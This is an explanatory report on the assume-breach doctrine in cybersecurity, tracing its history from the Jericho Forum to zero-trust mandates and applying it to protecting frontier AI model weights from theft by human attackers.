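# The assume-breach doctrine in cybersecurity and its application to the theft of frontier AI weights

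## What assuming a breach means, and what frontier AI developers have to protect

Assume breach is a rule in computer security that organisations should design and run their systems as though an attacker has already got in. An organisation that follows the rule still tries to keep attackers out, but it also plans to detect intruders, limit what they can reach, and recover afterwards. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have a particular reason to consider the rule, because a trained model is a set of files that an intruder can copy.

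### A break-in at an office

An accountant at an engineering firm opens an email that looks like a supplier's invoice. The attachment installs a program that gives a stranger control of the laptop. The trick is phishing, and the result is an intrusion: an attacker has access to some part of the system, though nothing valuable need have left it yet. (The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, has a wider glossary definition of *intrusion* that takes in failed attempts as well.)

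The firm had relied on perimeter defence. A mail filter and a firewall guarded the boundary, and the machines inside it trusted one another. According to the US National Security Agency's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021), an attacker on such a network tends to use the employee's credentials, map the network, gain higher privileges and go from machine to machine. Moving towards more valuable machines in this way is called lateral movement. At the engineering firm, the attacker reaches a server full of design drawings and sends the drawings to a computer abroad. Moving data out without permission is called exfiltration. Forty days after the email, a technician notices odd traffic. Those forty days are the dwell time, which the trade news site SecurityWeek defines as the number of days an attacker is present before detection.

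Real dwell times vary widely with the kind of attacker. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, and 122 days for espionage cases. The email in the example is also a little dated, since email phishing began only 6% of the 2025 intrusions, compared with 11% for phishing by telephone and 32% for the exploitation of software flaws. All of these figures come from intrusions that someone eventually found. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* warns that an attacker's presence can last for months or years and in the worst case may never be detected, so the medians probably understate how long attackers stay.

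Once the firm knows, it can wipe the laptop, change the passwords and shut the attacker out. The attacker keeps the drawings.

### The rule, and what it is often confused with

The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) gives the agency's current definition, which is that organisations should operate and defend their resources "under the assumption that an adversary already has presence within the environment". In practice this means refusing requests by default, and logging and inspecting configuration changes, access to resources and network traffic. Because the defender doesn't know which machines the adversary has reached, cleaning one is not enough, and every machine has to be treated as possibly compromised. NIST also lists several techniques that work even if the intruder is never detected, including dividing a network into segments in advance and keeping redundant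 components.

Some official wording makes the rule sound like a forecast. The NSA wrote in 2021 that the zero trust model, an architecture that trusts no request because of where on the network it comes from, assumes a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred". But a planning rule can be sound when the forecast is false. Take a firm with a 5% chance of a serious intrusion in any year. An intrusion would cost it $10 million on a network without internal barriers and $2 million on a network with them, and the barriers cost $100,000 a year. (The figures are invented.) The barriers save an expected $400,000 a year, four times their price, although in nineteen years out of twenty no serious intrusion takes place. More generally, planning for a breach pays when

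p × (L₀ − L₁) > C

where p is the chance of a breach, L₀ the loss without preparation, L₁ the loss with it, and C the cost of preparing. A high p helps the case, but the case also needs a real gap between L₀ and L₁. If preparation hardly reduces the loss, then even certainty of a breach is no reason to pay for it. Microsoft treats the matter as a rule in this sense: it holds to what it calls an "Assume Breach posture" despite its stated confidence in its own defences.

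Defence in depth is a different idea from assume breach. NIST's *defense-in-depth* entry defines it as a strategy that sets up barriers across multiple layers of an organisation, so that an attacker who passes one meets another. Those barriers may all be designed to keep attackers out. The engineering firm could have installed a mail filter, a firewall and antivirus software and still left the drawings open to any laptop that got past them. Under assume breach, a designer starts with a hostile laptop already inside the network, asks why an accountant's machine can open design drawings, and removes that access. The two ideas combine easily, and most serious security plans use both.

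Organisations that assume a breach still try to prevent one. Microsoft lists many preventive measures of its own, including multifactor authentication, prompt patching, administrator rights that expire, and cameras and fences around data centres. In *Prevent or reduce business damage from a breach*, the company advises customers to prevent attacks as far as possible and to minimise the damage when one succeeds. The NSA likewise presents zero trust as an addition to perimeter security.

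### What weights are

A large AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and models published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the weights as massive matrices. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by these matrices, layer by layer, to work out the next piece of the reply. An inference server is a machine that holds the weights and does this work for users.

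*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that weights are worth stealing because they are the product of everything that went into training: the data, the algorithms and the computing power. By one estimate, the computing power cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the work and expense of training but still needs computers to run the model, which is far cheaper than training it. The thief also needs a description of the model's architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights. The developer's monitoring and usage limits don't apply to the stolen copy because they run on the developer's servers.

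Encryption protects weights only part of the time. A developer can encrypt them in storage and in transit between machines, but they must normally be decrypted in a chip's memory for the model to run. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but they require many times more computation. Confidential computing is more practical. The hardware decrypts data only inside a sealed area that the rest of the machine cannot read. RAND's experts strongly favoured this approach, though RAND judged that it was not yet ready for production in mid-2024. Even with confidential computing, unencrypted weights exist inside the sealed area, although that area is smaller and better protected than the whole machine. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet therefore keeps usable copies of the weights on machines that constantly process requests from outsiders.

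RAND wrote in 2024 that frontier models reached terabytes in size, relying on an outside estimate for GPT-4. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours. The files are therefore easy to carry away on a drive but fairly conspicuous when sent over a network, and RAND counted their size as an advantage for the defender.

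Weights also differ from a developer's other secrets in size. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a valuable training technique can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, whereas a developer can gather its weights on a few secured servers. But according to the FAR.AI talk, some weights have also been stored on researchers' laptops.

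### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

How well a developer must guard its weights depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND sorted attacks into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. Each category has an approximate limit on the people, time and money for a single operation. The table condenses the definitions as reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

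| Security level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | 1, with some professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
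| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders don't fit the OC3 row well. A disgruntled researcher doesn't have the row's $1 million budget or ten-person team, but does have a badge and a password. RAND grouped insiders with syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment.

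The step from OC4 to OC5 matters most for frontier models. The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the handful that such a state ranks above all others. An OC5 attacker, called a top-tier state attacker here, also has legal cover, the ability to intercept communications, and infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades. RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach and thought that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

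RAND's upper security levels already include a good deal of assume-breach thinking. At SL3, RAND writes, "one must assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities". It calls for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

These levels rest on the judgement of the experts RAND interviewed, who disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND left planning for the aftermath of a theft outside its scope, so a developer's level describes how hard its weights are to steal but not how much harm would follow, which an assume-breach planner would also want to know.

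### Three assumptions under one phrase

When people apply "assume breach" to frontier AI, they may mean any of three things:

- **The intrusion assumption:** an attacker is inside the developer's network.
- **The eventual-theft assumption:** somebody will copy the weights at some point.
- **The past-theft assumption:** a rival already has them.

Suppose a developer's security team assumes that an attacker controls one researcher's laptop, but doesn't know which. This is the intrusion assumption, and it calls for internal measures. The team can require two people to approve any access to the weights, and make researchers use an interface that returns a model's answers without exposing its files. It can also search for the intruder. If these measures succeed, the weights never leave the developer's systems. The compromise is recoverable because the team can stop the harm by removing the intruder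 and replacing any passwords the laptop exposed.

Suppose instead that the developer expects a top-tier state attacker to copy its next model within two years, whatever the security team does. Better security may still delay the theft, but a developer that assumes eventual theft should also use that time to prepare. If the model is very good at finding software flaws, the developer can give the maintainers of widely used programs access before release, so that they can fix the flaws before a thief can use the model to find them. This early access would not help the developer detect an intruder on a laptop.

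Suppose a government learns that a foreign intelligence service copied the weights last month. The maintainers' head start has largely gone. Under the past-theft assumption, the government needs to estimate how many copies of the model the other state has the chips to run, and to rewrite any defence plan that relied on a technical lead. Guarding the remaining copies is still worthwhile. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public, but theft by one intelligence service does not immediately give every criminal group access.

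Evidence for one of these assumptions may be no evidence for another. Mandiant's dwell times make it reasonable to plan for an undetected intruder, but they do not show that the intruder can move terabytes out unnoticed. An employee with authorised access could also steal the weights on a portable drive, without any outside intruder. Confusing the assumptions can lead to bad decisions. A developer that assumes its weights are already stolen, when it has only suffered an intrusion, may stop guarding files it could have kept. A government that expects eventual theft but funds only better network monitoring will have no plan for when the weights turn up abroad.

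## How planning for intrusion became official doctrine

In May 2021 President Joe Biden told US civilian agencies to plan their networks as though a breach had already happened or soon would. Companies that wanted to let more people into their networks first argued for this approach around 2004. As foreign intelligence services broke into the Pentagon, Google and, in 2020, several federal departments at once, the argument shifted to intruders.

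### The Jericho Forum's case against the perimeter

Firewalls became standard in the 1990s, but engineers knew from the start that they did little to stop an intruder who got past them. In 1990 Bill Cheswick, who worked on AT&T's internet gateway, described the design as a crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre. Most organisations could accept this weakness because few outsiders needed access to their internal networks.

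That changed as suppliers, contractors and staff working from home began to need the same files as people in the office. Companies were also linking their software through web services, which let programs call one another over the channels that carry ordinary web pages. A firewall that lets web pages through tends to let these calls through as well. According to *Jericho* (2005), a post on a software blog, Aidan Ward and a co-author criticized the "fortress" model of security on these grounds in a 2002 set of reports on web services.

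In early 2004 a group of large, mostly European companies formed the Jericho Forum to press the case. The Forum was part of the Open Group, a standards body, and buyers of security products led it. They called their programme de-perimeterisation, meaning changing an organisation and its technology so that it could trade and collaborate safely across its old boundary.

Suppose the engineering firm from the earlier example hires a fabricator to build what it designs. With perimeter defence, the fabricator's staff need an account inside the firewall, where they can probably reach the payroll too. The Forum would have the firm protect the drawings server itself and check the fabricator's staff there, wherever they connect from. *The Jericho Forum* (2005), a conference paper, describes such a network. Every machine protects itself against network attacks, and a shared service checks who users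 are and what they may do on all the servers.

The plan required computers secure enough to run on an open network. Many at the time were not, and a firm that took down its firewall before fixing them would have been worse off. The shared login service was also an attractive target, since whoever controlled it could pose as anyone. The Forum's case was mainly about access, so a company could accept all of it, stop basing its trust in machines on their location, and still have no plan for finding an intruder.

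### Spies on military and company networks

The worry about intruders came largely from the armed forces. Rick Howard commanded the US Army's computer emergency response team in 2003, when the Defense Department discovered a Chinese espionage campaign now known as Titan Rain. Howard (2022) recalls in *History of Infosec* that the team had worried more about low-level crime until then, and afterwards had to prepare for attacks by states.

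Five investigators looked into odd behaviour on a Pentagon network in October 2008 and discovered 1,500 pieces of malware from Russia, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026). The intruders had reached a classified network. Such networks are separate from the public internet, which is about as strong a perimeter as an organisation can have, but the malware had crossed it on a flash drive. The breach led to the creation of US Cyber Command.

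A little over a year later, in mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack on its corporate systems, part of a campaign that researchers named Operation Aurora. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), a blog post of 12 January, disclosed that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in fields from finance to chemicals. Google believed the attackers wanted the email of Chinese human rights activists. They seem to have got into only two such accounts and to have seen account details and subject lines, but no messages.

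Microsoft confirmed within days that the attackers had used a flaw in its Internet Explorer browser for which no fix yet existed. Even a company that had installed every available update would have been vulnerable.

Google traced the attack to China but did not directly accuse the Chinese government. The day after the announcement, Villeneuve (2010) wrote in *Google's New Approach* that the government's role was unclear. Twelve years later, Howard attributed the attack to the Chinese government without qualification.

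Howard credits Aurora with two lasting effects. First, companies began to admit to breaches, which he says no commercial company would have done before. That is probably too strong, though Google did describe its disclosure as an unusual step. Second, Google rebuilt its internal network on zero-trust lines, in the project it later called BeyondCorp. In its January 2010 statement, Google mentioned "infrastructure and architectural improvements" based on what it had learned from the attack, but did not explain what they were.

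### The Forrester papers

John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, brought zero trust to a wide audience. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) criticised an old industry saying that a network should be like an M&M, hard outside and soft inside. The paper came out on 14 September 2010, eight months after Google's announcement, but doesn't mention Aurora. It opens with ten Russian spies whom the United States had expelled that July after they had spent years living as travel agents, consultants and estate agents, and then discusses a corrupt help-desk worker.

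The worker was Philip Cummings, whose employer supplied software for use with the big American credit bureaus. His job gave him access to its clients' passwords. A crime syndicate offered him $60 for each credit report, and he set up a laptop so that his partners could download the reports themselves. Cummings left the company in 2000, but the downloads went on until 2002. They exposed about 30,000 people to identity theft, at a cost of at least $2.7 million. Ford Motor Credit noticed the problem after reviewing its bills and hearing complaints from consumers, but his old employer and the credit bureaus did not.

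Kindervag concluded that the flaw was the distinction between a trusted inside and an untrusted outside. Firewalls had one port labelled "trusted" and another labelled "untrusted", and Cummings had been on the trusted side. Security staff often quoted Ronald Reagan's "trust but verify", but they trusted by default and verified little. Kindervag proposed trusting no part of the network. Staff would treat all traffic as a threat until they had verified it, give each user only the access the job required, and inspect and log traffic inside the network as well as at its edge.

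The Cummings case is weak support for a new architecture, because he relied on genuine passwords and changing them on the day he left would probably have ended the scheme. The flash-drive infection of the military's Central Command, which Kindervag mentions only briefly, better supports inspecting internal traffic. The code had spread undetected on both classified and unclassified systems, and Kindervag took this as a sign that organisations inspected very little of what moved inside their networks.

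Kindervag acknowledged in an endnote to his paper that zero trust builds on the Jericho Forum's ideas. Howard likewise thinks the idea had been around for years before the paper gave it a settled form. On its *Zero Trust* page, Forrester dates Kindervag's concept to 2009, which would place it before the news of Aurora. The Forum had wanted to let partners in, but Kindervag added a different reason for the approach, which was to limit what people already inside could do.

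The 2010 paper barely covers recovery. A later Forrester text on NIST's website is closer to what security staff now mean by "assume breach", because it calls for strong incident management as well as distrust of all traffic.

### "Adversaries will get in"

Three months after Kindervag's paper, Debora Plunkett, who ran the NSA directorate responsible for protecting national security networks, made the same assumption in public. On 16 December 2010 she told a conference in Washington that "we have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in". She said the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed. Fox News reported that she also warned against relying on components that an adversary might already have compromised, and that the NSA was using audits and developing sensors to hunt for intruders.

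Her words fit the 2008 breach much better than the WikiLeaks disclosures, although she did not name the breach in the reported remarks. WikiLeaks had just begun to publish some 250,000 American diplomatic cables, but she declined to discuss that leak, and its suspected source was a soldier rather than a foreign hacker.

At the same event, Mike McConnell, a former director of the NSA and of national intelligence, went beyond Plunkett's assumption of intrusion and came close to saying that the theft had already happened. He said an outside inspection of major computer systems had found that adversaries had penetrated every one of any consequence and could take information from it at will.

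By 2010, none of this was new to specialists. eWeek, a trade publication, described the NSA as taking "some old advice" to heart. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, thought Plunkett's statement wasn't much of a revelation, since designers of good layered security had always allowed for breaches. The statement was news because it came from Plunkett, whose own directorate was supposed to keep adversaries out of the country's most sensitive networks. She had little to gain from admitting that it couldn't. McConnell's claim deserves a little more caution, because by then he led the intelligence business at Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that worked for the government.

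The same caution applies to the best-known version of the idea, which sounds more fatalistic when quoted alone than it did in context. Michael Hayden, another former NSA director, was advising companies at the Chertoff Group, a security consultancy, when he said, "Fundamentally, if somebody wants to get in, they're getting in." O'Reilly's *Assume breach*, an extract from a security handbook, dates the remark to 2012 and treats it as the core of the approach. CBS News' *FBI fighting two-front war on growing enemy* shows that Hayden was talking about companies with a commercial secret that a foreign state would want. He went on to say that the Chertoff Group told such clients they were in the fight whether they knew it or not and were almost certainly penetrated already, but should take heart because other lines of defence could still limit the damage.

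### Who said it first

People sometimes credit Kirk Bailey, a security chief at the University of Washington, with coining the phrase "assumption of breach". Wonderlane (2007), a blog that draws on an interview with him, describes a senior executive with no staff of his own but with the power to shut down any system at the university. His job and its timing make the claim plausible, but it remains unproven.

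Microsoft dates its own strategy, which it calls Assume Breach, to 2009, when it began to organise the work around one team of attackers and one of defenders. The strategy cannot date from about 2015, as some later accounts say, because Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014), a post from November of that year, already refers to practices that had been in place for many years. The 2009 date rests on the company's own recollection. If it is correct, Google's disclosure of January 2010 cannot have prompted the strategy, and at least two large organisations were moving the same way before either could have copied the approach from the other's public statements.

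### SolarWinds and the federal mandates

For ten years after Plunkett's speech, no general order required civilian agencies to build zero-trust networks. The SolarWinds breach led to one. SolarWinds sold network-management software called Orion, and in 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in its updates. About 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The intruders chose far fewer to exploit, including nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies.

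Agencies that followed standard security advice and kept their software up to date let the intruders in by installing the updates, which carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. Einstein, the government's system for monitoring traffic at the edge of its networks, mainly checked for known signs of attack and missed this one. At some victims, the intruders also forged the tokens that a central login service issues to confirm users' identities. The Jericho design relied on a shared service with this same weak point.

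The operation ran for about nine months before anyone exposed it. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, discovered it in part because staff questioned a second phone registered to an employee's account. The intruder had already got past FireEye's perimeter defenses and was caught by a check on activity inside the network.

Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021. It gave the head of each agency sixty days to draw up a plan for moving to a zero-trust architecture. Its definition of the term repeats, almost word for word, the NSA's sentence from that February about breaches being inevitable. The order also called for a standard incident-response playbook, better logs, and tools to detect intruders on individual machines.

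In January 2022, the White House budget office turned the plans into requirements with a memo known as M-22-09, and gave agencies until the end of September 2024 to meet them. Staff had to log in using methods that a fake website cannot capture, such as a physical security key. Agencies had to keep a full inventory of their devices and encrypt web traffic even on internal networks. Each agency also had to make at least one internal system of moderate sensitivity safely usable over the public internet, without the VPN that normally brings remote staff inside the perimeter. The Jericho Forum had been asking for a very similar change in 2004.

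The armed forces had a separate programme. The NSA's 2021 guidance recommended zero trust for the most sensitive national security systems, and in November 2022 the Defense Department published a strategy with a deadline at the end of September 2027. By then its components must complete 91 listed activities to reach what the department calls the target level. A further 61 make up an advanced level. (The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had warned in 2013 that the department could not be confident of its systems against the most capable attackers.)

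As of late 2026, the civilian deadline has passed and the military deadline is about ten months away. In July 2024, two months before the civilian deadline, The Washington Times (2024) still described the administration as implementing the framework. President Trump's cybersecurity order of June 2025 amended a later Biden order but did not revoke Executive Order 14028. For the military programme, the NSA issued implementation guidelines in 2026 to help organisations reach the target level. None of these mandates governs how a private AI developer runs its own network, except where a government contract imposes some of their requirements.

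### Why officials changed their minds, and what they kept

The official steps toward assuming breach followed break-ins by foreign states, and in several of these the usual preventive measures worked as designed but did not keep the attackers out. Attackers used a flash drive to reach a classified network that was isolated from other networks, exploited a browser flaw that had no patch yet, and got in through a properly signed software update. Commercial interest may also have helped the doctrine spread, because Forrester, Booz Allen Hamilton and the Chertoff Group all sold advice, and customers who believe intruders are already inside will want more of it. But that interest does not explain why the NSA embraced the idea, or why the government made it compulsory only after SolarWinds.

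Officials still tried to prevent breaches. Executive Order 14028 lists prevention first among its priorities, ahead of detection and remediation, and the login rules in M-22-09 are meant to keep attackers out. Runtime's *Microsoft's ongoing cloud security problem* reports that Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pressed software vendors after SolarWinds to build in more protection by default. Microsoft's Shinder likewise told customers in *Lessons Learned* to keep up their preventive work. The O'Reilly handbook's account of a change "from prevent breach to assume breach" is therefore misleading about what the organisations behind the doctrine did.

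Some of them thought better defence of either kind would not be enough. Hallman, a former CIA deputy director, told The Washington Times that the United States needed resilience because attacks on its most sensitive systems were certain, but that it also had to go on the offensive against its adversaries because nothing was reliably deterring them. Broadband Breakfast reports that four NSA directors agreed at a conference in March 2026 that the country had not achieved deterrence in cyberspace.

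Practice outside government has moved more slowly. Mike Hamilton, Seattle's former security chief, now works with water utilities, small counties and rural hospitals. He told Fortune (2025) that the industry was right to shift from trying to stop every intrusion to limiting the harm, but was not doing so nearly fast enough.

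## Zero trust and how it decides each request

NIST published the standard description of zero trust in August 2020, nine months before President Biden ordered civilian agencies to plan for it. That document, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), assumes that an attacker is already present and that an organisation's own network deserves no more trust than any other.

Zero trust is one design that follows from the assume-breach premise. If an intruder may already be on the office network, a machine's presence there is no reason to trust it, and the organisation has to judge each request on other grounds. Red teaming, logging and recovery planning follow from the same premise, and an organisation can adopt any of them without zero trust. Rose and colleagues designed their zero trust architecture to prevent data breaches and limit lateral movement, so a firm could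 build all of it and still have no tested backups.

### The seven tenets

Rose and colleagues define zero trust by seven tenets, which they present as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. The organisation secures all communication, including traffic that never leaves the building.
3. It grants access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task requires.
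4. It decides by a policy that takes account of the current state of the user, the software and the device, and sometimes of behaviour and surroundings.
5. It monitors the condition of every device it owns or works with, and trusts none of them inherently.
6. It checks identity and permission before allowing access, and goes on checking during the session.
7. It collects as much information as it can about its devices, network and traffic, and uses it to improve security.

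Least privilege, in the third tenet, means permission to do only what the task requires. An employee who only needs to read a file cannot delete it, and access to one server does not grant access to another.

Rose and colleagues illustrate the flaw in a conventional network with an airport. Security staff screen passengers once, then treat everyone in the boarding area as equally safe. A checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, so the area beyond it should be as small as possible. Organisations do this through segmentation, which divides a network into zones, each with its own gateway. In the finest version, micro-segmentation, a zone may hold a single server.

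### The path of one request

Three components handle a request. The policy engine decides whether to allow it, and the policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing a connection. The connection passes through the policy enforcement point, which in one common arrangement has two parts: a small program on the user's laptop, called an agent, and a gateway directly in front of the server.

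Suppose a designer at the engineering firm opens a drawing on a company laptop. The agent forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. If the engine approves, it logs the decision, and the administrator sends the agent and the gateway what they need to connect, such as a network address and a key for that session. The drawing then travels to the laptop encrypted. The administrator closes the connection when the designer has finished, or sooner if the session times out or something triggers a security alert. All messages about permission travel on a separate channel that ordinary laptops and servers cannot reach directly.

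The engine bases its decision on several signals. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft practice guide, lists the user's identity, role and location, whether their behaviour is consistent, the health and credentials of the device, and the sensitivity of the resource. The engine judges the health of the designer's laptop by comparing the laptop's software and updates with the firm's inventory. Sensitivity determines how strict the engine should be. The firm might demand a physical security key and a company laptop for drawings of an unreleased product, but only a password for the canteen menu. The engine can also use outside reports of current attacks.

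Rose and colleagues describe two ways to combine these signals. Under a criteria-based rule, a request must pass every test that the organisation has set for the resource. Under a score-based rule, the engine gives each signal a weight and compares the total with a threshold. In the simplest version, a request succeeds when

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ > T

where each s is the score for one signal, each w is its weight, and T is the threshold for that resource. Say identity has a weight of 0.4, and device health and behaviour have 0.3 each. A request with perfect scores for identity and device but only 0.2 for behaviour totals 0.76. It fails if the drawings require 0.8 and succeeds if they require 0.75. (The numbers are invented.) Scoring lets good signals make up for a bad one, which helps a designer who is working unusually late, but also helps a thief who has the designer's laptop.

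The engine may evaluate each request alone or also consider the user's recent history. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. An engine that tracks history can raise an alert if the count suddenly passes 100, while one that evaluates each request alone may approve them all because each is permitted.

### A stolen laptop on two networks

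Now suppose that a thief has an accountant's laptop and password. The engineering firm has 20 servers, of which the accountant needs three, for accounts, email and expenses. On a flat network, meaning one with no internal barriers, the theft might go like this:

1. The thief logs in through the firm's VPN with the accountant's password. The firewall now treats the laptop as an inside machine.
2. The thief scans the network and finds all 20 servers and every colleague's computer.
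3. The drawings server accepts any inside machine, so the thief copies the drawings.
4. The thief takes over a computer that lacks a recent security update and finds an administrator's password on it.
5. With that password the thief can log in to every server, including the one that holds the backups, and create new accounts.

By this stage the firm can't get the thief out by changing the accountant's password, because the thief no longer needs it.

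Suppose instead that the firm has segmented its network, put a gateway in front of each server, and issued login credentials that expire after an hour:

1. The password isn't enough, because logging in also takes a physical key. But the accountant kept the key in the laptop bag, so the thief has that too.
2. The thief scans the network and finds almost nothing. The servers accept connections only through their gateways, and a gateway opens only after the policy engine has approved the request.
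3. The thief asks for the drawings. The engine refuses, because accountants have no permission to see them, and logs the attempt.
4. The thief opens the accounts server. The engine approves, because the user, the laptop and the request all look normal. The thief can now read the ledger and perhaps change a supplier's bank details.
5. The accountant reports the loss. The firm marks the laptop as stolen, the engine refuses any further requests from it, and the policy administrator closes the open sessions. If the thief has copied a credential to another computer, it stops working within the hour.

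The thief reaches three servers instead of twenty and loses access to those three soon after the firm learns of the theft. Three servers can still be enough to do harm, since a payment to a false supplier may be hard to recover. The harm also depends on whose laptop was stolen, because with a designer's laptop the thief could have reached the drawings on either network. Rose and colleagues expect attackers to target the accounts that have permission to access what they want. At an AI developer, those accounts would belong to the staff whose jobs require access to the weights.

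### BeyondCorp

After Operation Aurora, Google built the first large zero-trust network, BeyondCorp, for its own staff. Ward and Beyer's 2014 paper *BeyondCorp* explained that Google was removing its privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications to the internet. Google wanted every employee to be able to work from an untrusted network without a VPN.

Google (2019) gives three principles for the system. The network a person connects from does not determine which services they can use. Access depends on what Google knows about the user and the device. The system authenticates, authorises and encrypts every request. This last rule is stricter than NIST's third tenet, which allows access for a session and allows the check to have been made "sometime recently".

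BeyondCorp also differs from the engineering firm's network in the example because it does not rely mainly on segmentation to protect sensitive resources, according to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a website about the framework. Rose and colleagues treat segmentation as one of three approaches, along with rules based mainly on identity and networks that software reconfigures for each approved connection. They think a full solution needs elements of all three. An open network with strict identity checks is simpler for visitors and remote staff, but anyone with a basic connection can still scan it for targets or flood it with traffic.

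Moving a large workforce to such a system took time. According to Google's *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*, the company broke the work into pieces, built tools to diagnose why the system refused access, and ran an internal publicity campaign. Rose and colleagues warn that any organisation should expect a similar period of tuning, because badly configured policies will refuse requests they should approve.

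Google's *A new approach to enterprise security* states that most of the company's employees use BeyondCorp every day. Google also sells zero-trust products, so this is a vendor's figure. It shows that a very large company can work this way, but not how many intrusions the system has stopped or contained.

### What tests and audits have found

Better evidence on intrusions comes from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office pays red teams to attack military networks during exercises. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* report for fiscal year 2021 covers 15 assessments of the Pentagon's version of Microsoft Office 365. The testers concluded that zero-trust principles improved data protection there. They also thought zero trust could do better than perimeter defence if defenders had the right tools, staffing and training. The report does not quantify the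 improvement or describe a comparison group.

DOT&E carried out 49 assessments in fiscal year 2022. Its red teams routinely breached network perimeters, which supports the premise of zero trust but is weak evidence of how well the design works. According to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* report for that year, red teams in at least two of the military's major commands could not penetrate the headquarters network, or move around it even when the testers gave them access. Zero trust is meant to produce this result, but DOT&E credits it to staff who had hardened the networks and does not say how much of that work was zero trust.

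The next year's results show why movement inside a network matters. Most of the perimeters that DOT&E assessed in fiscal 2023 were effective, but red teams that got past them generally succeeded. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* report for 2023 also mentions some well-defended enclaves that had adopted zero-trust principles. Those enclaves had also been through several rounds of testing and repair, and DOT&E found that commands almost always improved after such a round. The reports offer a rough before-and-after comparison, but it can't separate the effect of zero trust from that of repeated testing.

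These results have two further limits. As of fiscal 2023, DOT&E had not seen a complete zero-trust implementation anywhere in the department. It also reported a large gap between its red teams and the most advanced attackers, who have more time, better tools and no exercise rules to follow. A network that stops a military red team might still fail against a top-tier state attacker.

The Navy has published a much better score for its Flank Speed service. The service runs on Microsoft's cloud and has more than 470,000 users, according to GovCIO's *How the Navy Is Scaling Zero Trust With Flank Speed*. In spring 2024 a purple team, in which attackers and defenders work together, spent a month testing it against the Pentagon's list of 152 zero-trust activities. NIWC Atlantic, a Navy engineering centre that took part, reports that Flank Speed achieved all 91 activities at the target level and 60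 of the 61 at the advanced level. PEO Digital, the Navy office responsible for the service, says the testers combined attempted break-ins with demonstrations of its features.

The score of 151 out of 152 measures how much of the list the service covers, not how often attackers failed. The Navy published the figure, but Microsoft helped test its own products, and Microsoft (2025) has since promoted the target-level result. DOT&E completed a separate report on Flank Speed in April 2024, but its published list of reports gives only the title.

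Other parts of the department have installed zero-trust systems without finding out whether they work. In fiscal 2024, the agency that runs the Pentagon's shared networks put a system called Thunderdome into service on an unclassified network. Thunderdome had been through an early cyber assessment, but according to DOT&E's *Digital Modernization Strategy (DMS)* report, it did not undergo an operationally realistic test that year, so DOT&E could not evaluate its effectiveness.

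Audits mostly measure planning. The *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) from GAO, Congress's audit office, examined 24 of the Defense Department's business IT programmes and found that four had no plan to adopt zero trust by the 2027 deadline. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance* (2025) checked whether the department had produced the strategy, architecture and plans that Congress required. Neither audit directly tested whether an intruder would get less far. The work will last well beyond 2027. Resnick (2025), who leads the Pentagon's zero-trust office, gives fiscal 2032 as the date for the department's ordinary IT systems to reach the advanced level.

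None of these tests compared similar networks with and without zero trust under the same attacks. The case for zero trust therefore rests mainly on its logic, supported by red-team results. That is a reasonable basis for adopting it, but too weak to show how much it reduces losses. Rose and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that researchers still had to develop measures of its success.

### How zero trust can fail

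Every connection on a zero-trust network depends on the policy engine and the policy administrator, so an attacker who controls them can get access to anything on the network. Rose and colleagues warn that someone with access to the engine's rules could change them without approval, or make a mistake that disrupts the organisation. A compromised policy administrator could admit a device that the engine would have refused. The SolarWinds intruders exploited a similar dependence on a central system when they forged login tokens.

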